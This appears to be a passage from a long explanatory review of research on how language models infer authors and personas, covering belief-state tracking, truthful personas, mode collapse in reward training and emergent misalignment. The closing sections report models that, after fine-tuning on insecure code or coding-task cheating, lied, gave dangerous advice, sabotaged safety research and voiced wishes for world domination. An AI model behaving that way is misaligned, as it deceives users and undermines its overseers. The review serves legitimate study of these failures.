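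One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it is the fixed 1 with probability 2/3 and the random bit with probability 1/3. If the next token is also a 1, the reader knows the exact position, because two 1s in a row occur only when the random bit follows the fixed 1. In general, if η is the belief state and x the new token, the update is

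$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here T^(x) gives, for each pair of states, the probability of emitting x and moving from the first state to the second. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. If a sequence starts with "0, 1" or "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is always 0 if the sequence started with "0, 1", and is 0 only a quarter of the time if it started with "1, 0". A network that stored only its next-token prediction would represent both cases the same way and predict less accurately one step later.

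Shai and colleagues plotted the belief states that an optimal observer would pass through and looked for the same shape in the networks' activations. For one process, the predicted shape was a fractal, and a linear map from the activations reproduced it. The shape disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which activation. In another process, many belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. For that process, distances between the networks' activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

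Each of these networks was trained on only one artificial process, with three to five hidden states, and the experiment did not test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. Two studies from 2026 go further.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six ordinary open-weight language models long strings of the letters F, Q and V produced by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these hidden Markov models for the study, so those 30 were almost certainly absent from the language models' training data. Prediction errors fell over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions, the models' predictions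 shifted towards those that the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not produce that shift.

This result shows that the limit Xie and colleagues found with unfamiliar concepts is not absolute. Large models did adapt to processes they had not seen, but they needed thousands of tokens to do so. A few lines are enough only when the model has already learned the right kind of text.

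The high R² values warrant some caution. Probes also recovered belief states surprisingly well from sequences with only short-range structure, so that structure alone can account for part of the fit. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the six models, typically predicted only about as accurately as a method that looks at the last three to five letters, so its activations contained information that its predictions did not fully reflect. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well, and results for the smallest model were weaker.

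Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid an artificial variable in ordinary-looking English rather than in strings of letters. As a language model generated the text, he steered its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, without labels for the variable.

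A probe on the new network picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance and 76% for an optimal observer with full access to the steered model. The observer could not do better because each token provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. At that rate, it takes 18 to 36 tokens to provide as much evidence as one cue that is six times more likely on an encyclopedia page, and by then the direction has usually changed.

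The fit to the optimal belief state was moderate (R² = 0.49). A second network, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognizing the current direction, and only a small part from learning which directions tend to follow others. On stretches before the first switch, where knowledge of the ring doesn't help, the two networks performed equally well, as the theory predicts. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so the evidence that the network tracked the variable doesn't show that its predictions depended on it.

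### Changing only the apparent author

If a model infers how reliable an author is, describing a more careful author in the prompt should make its answers more accurate. The best-known test uses *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that often elicit popular misconceptions from people and models. Andreas reports that GPT-3 answered about 38% of them truthfully with a standard prompt and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions.

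The prompt describing the professor, whose wording appears in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), also tells him to reply "I have no comment" unless he is completely certain. *TruthfulQA* counts that reply as true. Under the helpful prompt, 58% of answers were true but only 21% were both true and informative, so 37% were true but told the reader nothing useful. Changing the prompt had no significant effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. The experiment shows that describing the author changed how often GPT-3 repeated myths, but it doesn't show that the description led to more correct answers.

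Joshi, Rando and colleagues looked for this inference inside a model in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They propose that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that models group these sources into a "truthful persona". A persona here is the model's representation of whoever is producing the text. They applied a probe to the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, while it read a question and before it answered. The probe predicted whether the answer would be true with an F1 score of about 65%, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The probe did no better than chance when applied to activations from the instruction that preceded every question.

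They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some *TruthfulQA* questions and tested it on others. An automated judge rated 74% of its answers as true, up from 39%. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not help, but putting twenty true examples in the prompt improved the results substantially without further training.

Their most informative experiment uses invented arithmetic. Each operator has a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Each equation starts with a token that names its author. Some authors nearly always use the true meanings, and others nearly always use the false ones. After training, the researchers tested the network on authors it had seen use only three of the four operators. For the fourth operator, the network predicted true answers for reliable authors and false answers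 for unreliable ones.

This broke down when the fully trained authors were each reliable on different operators, so no group was consistently truthful. The network then gave false answers on the fourth operator for the most truthful of the new authors, because the most similar author was wrong on that operator. Probes showed that the network encoded both the true and the false answer whichever author it was imitating. The author token seems to have determined which one it wrote. If large models work the same way, a model that gives a false answer may still encode the true one.

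### Bugs in the prompt

Code is a good test because a computer can check whether the continuation works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, compared prompts containing correct code with prompts containing subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The paper argues that this was not simply because buggy prompts were too unusual for the model, since public code contains plenty of similar bugs.

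*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code after both buggy and bug-free prompts, but that the gap between the two grew with size. It attributes this to the training data, where buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor reproduces the pattern more faithfully. If the gap came from a lack of skill, it would more likely shrink as models improved.

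*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a much larger effect, but it is weaker evidence that models imitate careless programmers. Models had to finish a program whose first half contained a potential bug, and on one benchmark their success rate fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%. This task is harder than continuing from sound code, because a correct answer has to work around the flaw. Imitating a careless programmer would also mean reacting to the bug, but in one of the two most common failures, the model wrote the same continuation as it would have without the bug.

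More recent work suggests that frequency in the training data doesn't fully determine what a model predicts either. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked pairs of buggy and repaired code against models' training data. For 14% of the pairs, only the repair appeared in the data, and for 7%, only the bug did. The models generated the buggy version more often, even where the repair was more common in the training data. This is evidence against the view that models reproduce the average of their training data. But the study varied exposure in training, not the quality of the prompt, so it doesn't show that the models inferred a careless author.

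### Could it all be surface style?

A model receives only text, so in one sense style has to explain these effects. The more serious objection is that a model links formal prose directly to the phrases that usually follow it, without estimating how accurate the author is. Joshi and colleagues suggest that their probe on the questions may have picked up style or false assumptions in the wording, and they caution that the features behind the truthful persona could be spurious.

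The same doubt applies to their training results. Many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could improve substantially by learning to say it. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised accuracy only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, a much clearer effect. There is therefore stronger evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new material than that truthfulness does.

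The Codex result is harder to attribute to style, since a subtle bug leaves a program's layout, comments and variable names mostly unchanged. The model could still be copying a particular mistake without representing the programmer's general competence. Copying cannot explain the arithmetic network's result, because the network applied an author's reliability to an operator it had never seen that author use. However, that network was given a token identifying the author, while a model reading a web page has to infer the author from the prose. A more decisive test would use natural text that is either polished but factually wrong or sloppy but accurate, and measure whether the accuracy of the model's continuation follows the text's style or its accuracy.

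## Why trained assistants favour one typical answer

A base model's answers to the same prompt should vary from one sample to the next, because the documents it learned from vary. Post-trained assistants' answers vary much less. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for diversifying answers, describe a chatbot that plays rock, paper, scissors and opens with rock 99 times in 100. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than one in ten were named Astrid.

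A model is *mode-seeking* when it concentrates its probability on one or a few answers instead of reproducing the spread of answers. *Mode collapse* is the resulting loss of variety.

Mode-seeking differs from both averaging and confidence. A model that always opens with rock isn't averaging, because rock isn't a compromise between paper and scissors, and a model that reproduced how people play would use all three. A low temperature can't explain Astrid, because Lanchantin and colleagues left the temperature at 1. A model that names Paris as the capital of France 98% of the time has good reason to be confident, since no other answer is right. But rock is no better than paper as an opening move, and a player who always opens with it will lose to anyone who notices. Researchers therefore look for mode-seeking in tasks with many good answers, such as writing jokes or naming a US state.

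### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Most explanations of mode-seeking use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order in which one compares them. Let p(y) be the target probability of answer y, and q(y) the model's probability. The forward divergence is on the left and the reverse divergence on the right:

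$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The forward divergence averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that the target contains. The reverse divergence averages over the model's answers, so it is large when the model gives answers that are rare in the target, but leaving answers out increases it only a little.

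Suppose the target is 60% A and 40% B, and a model gives A 98% of the time. The forward divergence is 0.90 and the reverse is 0.42. If the model never gives B, the forward divergence becomes infinite, while the reverse rises only to 0.51.

Prediction training minimises the forward KL divergence from the training text to the model, because log loss equals that divergence plus a constant. Reward training, the later part of post-training, usually includes a reverse KL divergence. This change of direction may not explain mode collapse, even though textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

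In the textbook example, forward and reverse KL give different results because a single bell curve cannot fit two clusters. If half the sources put a battle's dead near 10,000 and half near 20,000, forward KL centres the curve on 15,000, while reverse KL puts it on one of the clusters. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out that a more flexible model can match both clusters, and that both divergences are zero when it does. They look for the cause of mode collapse in the target that reward training sets.

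### The target of reward training

In a common form of reward training, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to score answers from their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the text coherent:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the strength of the penalty and p₀ is the starting model. The starting model has usually had some training on example dialogues, but it can also be a base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model.

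The best possible q takes only a few lines to derive. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Let Z be the sum of p₀(y)exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into a proper probability distribution, q\*, and the objective becomes

$$J(q)=-\beta\,D(q\,\|\,q^*)+\beta\ln Z, \qquad q^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

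The term β ln Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is q\* itself. Each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). For any two answers, Z cancels:

$$\frac{q^*(A)}{q^*(B)}=\frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, which sets the difference in reward between two answers equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, the trained assistant's odds of giving A rather than B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. It therefore gives A 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred B.

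*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this two-answer result and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the assistant gives A when the starting model is equally likely to give A or B.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
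| 60% | 60% | 98% | More than 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | More than 99.9999% |

The penalty does not prevent this because it is smaller than the gain in reward. Dropping one of two equally likely answers adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the divergence, which makes the penalty at most 0.069 at β = 0.1. Moving from an even split to A alone raises the average reward by 0.20.

Developers sometimes adjust β during training instead of fixing it in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply this method to language models did this to keep the divergence near a chosen level. Even so, the divergence is a total for the whole answer, and a single two-way choice can add at most 0.69 nats to it.

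*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the starting model can give keeps a probability above zero. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so in practice the model will never give the other answer.

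### Would a forward penalty help?

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the loss of diversity in reasoning models to the reverse divergence. Li and colleagues added a training term that pulls the model's probabilities for a group of sampled answers towards a spread based on the answers' rewards. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, their measure of solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. But the new term changed the target as well as the divergence, since the target in standard training without an entropy bonus is only the highest-reward answer. The improvement therefore doesn't show which change mattered.

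GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for a forward penalty:

$$q(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 60–40 example with β = 0.1, this formula gives A 89% of the time instead of 98%. With β = 0.01, B keeps about 1%, whereas a reverse penalty leaves it less than one chance in 10¹⁷. Reversing the penalty therefore saves a good deal of the minority answer, but the majority's answer still dominates.

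When two answers receive the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the exponential term in the ratio equals 1. The optimum then keeps the starting model's ratio between them, whatever the value of β, so the rarer correct answer stays just as rare relative to the other.

Training can narrow a model's answers more than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which was already more likely in the starting model. The formula predicts less collapse, unless the starting model hardly ever wrote 2.

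Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. In their idealised setting with no penalty, the log-ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where a is the *advantage*, the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the model writes 1 in 60% of its attempts, 2 in 30%, and something invalid in 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so 1 and 2 both have an advantage of 0.1. But 1 gets a push of 0.06 and 2 only 0.03, because the model produces 1 twice as often. The lead widens, though more slowly as the invalid answers disappear and the advantages shrink.

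GX-Chen and colleagues countered this by raising the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, just enough to cancel that model's bias. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often, so reward training does not have to cause collapse.

### Raters prefer familiar text

The 60–40 example doesn't explain why raters prefer A. If their preferences were unrelated to how conventional an answer is, training would amplify odd answers as readily as conventional ones. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour typical text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

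Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculated each answer's per-token probability under two large base models. More probable answers tended to have higher helpfulness scores. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

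They then split the reward into the answer's true usefulness and a bonus of α ln p₀(y) for being typical. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$q^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several answers are equally useful, the assistant's probability for each is the starting model's probability raised to a power greater than 1, then rescaled. Suppose the starting model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. With α and β both at 0.1, the power is 2 and the split becomes 69–31. Raising α to 0.5 makes the power 6 and the split 92–8. The measured 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because it describes probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

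Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and typical text may be clearer, which raters would be right to reward. The HelpSteer result therefore doesn't show that familiarity itself caused the higher scores. But even if clarity is the cause, rewarding typical text pushes the assistant towards the answers its starting model was already most likely to give.

### Much of the variety goes before reward training

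Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of diversity at each training stage of Tulu-3 70B, an open model whose developers published intermediate checkpoints. Each checkpoint continued poems, and its diversity score was 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of continuations, measured with a separate model that represents texts as vectors. The base model scored 45.4%. Training on example dialogues reduced this to 20.8%, and preference training with DPO reduced it to 10.8%. About 70% of the fall came before preference training.

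That first drop comes from much narrower training data, and neither the KL derivation nor typicality bias in ratings explains it. Training on example dialogues is ordinary prediction training, with no reward or KL penalty, so it reproduces the spread of its data. A corpus may contain thousands of poems that open in similar ways, while a set of example dialogues typically gives one answer for each prompt. These examples also train the model to write as a single default character.

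The base model's score probably overstates its useful variety, because base models often fail to follow instructions or produce off-topic text, and irrelevant text raises a score based on dissimilarity. Some of the fall from 45.4% to 20.8% could therefore be an improvement.

Reward training doesn't always reduce diversity noticeably. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions, the average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard method and 3.88 with another, a difference well within the margin of error. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO reduced diversity more when the model kept generating new answers to train on than when it used a fixed set. With newly generated answers, the training data becomes less varied as the model's answers do.

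### Asking for several answers

Collapse affects the answer to a particular request, so a different request may recover other answers. In *verbalized sampling*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. With Tulu-3 after DPO, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity score, compared with 24% for direct prompts.

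The stories show the difference more clearly than the scores. Zhang and colleagues asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," and printed three responses to the direct prompt. In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story has a friend emailing to say he is moving to Patagonia, another has the last star in the universe going out, and a third has a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

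Much of this gain may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. In one study, human judges rated how different pairs of outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompts, 2.93 with a request for several jokes and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The extra gain from probabilities was larger for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities raised the share of valid answers found from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

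Asking a model for a list produces varied answers because it changes the context. A model asked for one state can name California every time, but a list of five different states must include other states too. The model can therefore give a varied list and still almost always give the same answer when asked for just one state.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote beside the names of US states with how often those names occur in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The two distributions were close (KL divergence 0.12), whereas direct prompts kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. The close match suggests that information about the distribution of the training text survives post-training. However, more populous states appear more often in text, so a model could produce similar figures from information about state populations,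 without retaining any record of word frequencies.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, reports that simple changes to sampling or prompts also failed to fix the lack of variety. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), 100 requests to Qwen3-8B for a shade of blue produced about 18 different shades. A prompting method that uses random strings to add variety produced 16. Further training that rewarded distinct answers, provided they were good enough, raised the number to 40.

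Raising the temperature, the most obvious remedy, works poorly for long answers. Restoring the original 60–40 split from odds of 58 to 1 takes a temperature of 10. This is harmless when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In a story, the same temperature would apply to every token, including those needed to keep the sentences grammatical. When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the stories repeatedly featured a "Dr. Amelia". At a temperature of only 1.4, one of the stories broke down into non-words and scraps of code.

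### When the model can no longer take the other side

All these prompts work only if the model can still produce the answers it no longer gives by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether that ability lasts in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained 12 copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on example answers, one copy for each end of six dimensions.

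Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the side they had trained on for nearly all new questions with a neutral prompt. The researchers call this *default collapse*. It also occurred on questions about work and family, two topics the researchers had kept out of training. As training continued, the models became worse at taking the opposite side when the prompt told them to, which the researchers call *steerability loss*. In reward training and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made steerability worse.

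A model that fails to follow such an instruction might be unable to tell which option fits, or might recognise the right option and still choose the other. To find out which, the researchers described a value and asked only which option expressed it. The models also got this wrong on most of the questions where steering had failed. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability and mostly left the default answers unchanged. The ability to represent the other side had probably become hard to use rather than disappeared.

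Models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words. Some that no longer chose the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in prose, though this ability also declined with further training. The training examples all favoured one side, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims. The experiment therefore shows what sustained one-sided training can do, but it doesn't measure how much steerability any commercial assistant has lost.

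### Does the most common answer win?

Mode collapse shows that an assistant's answers don't reproduce the spread of its training text. Assistants may well sometimes give the most common answer in that text, but mode collapse isn't enough to show this, because the optimum doesn't require an assistant's favoured answer to be the base model's most probable answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues showed this in a small simulation with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, the other had a reward of 1, and the starting model gave the lower-reward answer about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the higher-reward answer will become the more common one when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. The reward can also outweigh the starting model's preference in the 60–40 example. If the starting model gave B five times as often as A, and the reward contributed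 odds of 58 to 1 in favour of A, the assistant would still give A 92% of the time.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and found that models repeated themselves and gave answers similar to one another's. The Decoder reports that the models sometimes used identical phrasing. According to oswarld's newsletter *AI Keeps Getting Smarter but It's Starting to Think Alike*, the study covered more than 70 models, and GPT-4o, Qwen and Phi-4 all compared time to a river. Such similarity between different companies' models might seem to come from the text they share.

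The river is an old cliché, so it may well be among the most common metaphors in human writing. But Astrid and Elara are far from the most common first names in English text. Companies also train on text generated by other models and collect ratings from people with similar tastes, and either practice could spread an answer that was rare in the original corpus. Agreement between finished assistants isn't enough to tell which of these causes is responsible.

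Dierking and colleagues separated the effects of the training text from those of post-training by training copies of the same model towards opposite ends of each dimension. Default collapse appeared for both ends of all six dimensions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. Copies with the same earlier training gave opposite answers to the same neutral questions.

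## How a model settles on who is speaking

Dierking and colleagues trained copies of a model to favour one side of a cultural question. The copies also took that side on topics the training did not cover, so the training had changed something more general than individual answers. One explanation is that post-training changes the *persona*, the model's working picture of the character whose words it is producing.

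### Persona, style, instructions and model

A style is a way of wording things, such as using short sentences or capital letters. A persona also includes what the speaker knows and wants, and how they would respond to a new subject. A kind film critic and a cruel one may both write short sentences, but they will say different things about a student's first film.

A persona also differs from the instruction that brings it out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes this distinction for the *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the conversation, using the example of a sycophantic persona. A model may rarely flatter anyone by default, yet do so when the system prompt requires unconditional agreement and the user asks whether remote work is always better. A persona can also appear when nobody has asked for it, and most of the evidence below concerns such cases.

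The persona is distinct from the model, which can voice many characters. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the persona to Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals people can discuss although he isn't real. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a classifier trained on posts that several language models had written under assigned personas. It picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6% of the texts, compared with 2.3% by chance. The assigned personas clearly affected the text, though a classifier can succeed by spotting each persona's favourite topics.

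### From simulators to the persona selection model

The pseudonymous writer janus developed the idea in the 2022 essay "Simulators", and Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles in 2023. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) groups both with Andreas's work on inferring authors. According to that paper, all three describe the base model as averaging its predictions over a distribution of possible characters. This is the mixture formula with characters in place of kinds of text.

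The fullest statement comes from three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They make two claims:

1. During pre-training (the prediction training that produces a base model), a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one of these personas, the Assistant, and this is the character that users primarily interact with.

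They conclude that the Assistant's traits largely explain how a chatbot behaves. They don't claim that the Assistant is the same in every conversation, that models always stay in character, or that post-training teaches no new skills.

The formal version of *the persona selection model* treats post-training as evidence about the Assistant. Write c for a possible character, x for a training prompt and y for the response the model learns to give. Bayes' rule then gives

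$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Characters who would have given response y to prompt x become more probable, and the others become less probable. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the conversation can shift it further. For example, a prompt with a long series of exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

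### What insecure code implies about its author

The best-known evidence for this account is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They gave GPT-4o further training, called *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

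*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from that work. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure responses word for word but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment.

According to Marks and colleagues, the explanation is what each response implies about its author. An unrequested flaw suggests somebody malicious, subversive or sarcastic, while a requested flaw suggests somebody following instructions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a careful engineer introduces an unrequested flaw 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 80%. Each unrequested flaw would then multiply the odds that the author is malicious rather than careful by 80.

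| Flawed responses seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| One | 77.9% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Two | 8.7% | 35.1% | 56.2% |
| Three | 0.2% | 13.5% | 86.3% |

If the user asks for the flaw and all three engineers would comply equally often, the first row never changes.

Real models shift much less than the table suggests. After 6,000 examples, the probability of the careful engineer should be close to zero, yet models trained on insecure code still give acceptable answers to most general questions. One likely reason is that prediction training changes a model very little once it assigns the example a high probability, so learning slows long before the model has seen all the examples. The table also omits a character who plants flaws in code but behaves well otherwise. The training examples are as likely to come from this character as from a malicious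 one, so no amount of insecure code can change the odds between the two.

The account could also fit the opposite result. Most insecure code on the web comes from well-meaning people who know little about security. If the trained models had stayed pleasant, a defender could have said that training had selected the persona of a careless programmer. That reading is less natural when every response contains a flaw, but nobody measured the probabilities in advance.

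Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to think of a modern group of writers who would do both.

### Why pooled averaging cannot explain the contrast

The two insecure datasets add exactly the same responses to the training text, so the difference in results has to come from the requests. The model learned different things from the same output in different contexts. If it had learned a pooled average that ignored the setting of each response, both datasets would have changed it in the same way. They would also have hardly changed its answers to questions about Nazis or medicine, since the responses contain only code. A model that always gave the most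 common pooled answer would also treat the two datasets alike.

This is stronger evidence against pooled averaging than for personas. A model might instead have learned to produce text like that found on parts of the web where sabotaged code and ugly opinions occur together. It would then be using a context-weighted mixture over kinds of text, without representing an individual character.

The contrast is also less reliable than the original result suggests. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced it in GPT-4.1, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports no such gap. Across three training runs, each tested at two points, misalignment ranged from 1.8% to 5.3% after ordinary insecure code and from 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version. The error ranges overlap too widely to conclude that the educational version is worse, but there is no sign that it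 is safer.

Emergent misalignment varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the paper's own benchmark and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. But only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect in both training runs, and six never showed it.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

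If an unrequested flaw makes the Assistant look malicious, a prompt that accounts for the flaw should prevent broader misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding a system prompt to every training example and removing it after training. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but its broader misalignment almost disappeared.

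The same prompt worked on a much stranger dataset, in which the responses expressed unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset had also made the model misaligned, although the data contained nothing harmful.

The wording of the prompt matters. A prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors worked, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves training with less to change. If a prompt raises the model's probability for a response from 1% to 90%, the log loss for that response falls from 4.6 to 0.1.

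The researchers tested this mechanism with two invented characters. They first trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on responses in capitalised Spanish, using one of these two system prompts. "You are Bob" kept the model from learning to speak Spanish in general about as well as a prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" doesn't mention Spanish, so the effect must have come from what the model had learned about Bob. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers could not say why.

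Anthropic reports a similar result in a setting closer to real model development. When it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking Claude to cheat during training prevented both behaviors.

### Personas that wait for a cue

Inoculation seems to restrict the bad behaviour to certain prompts rather than remove it. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment in their inoculated models with other system prompts, even "You write secure code".

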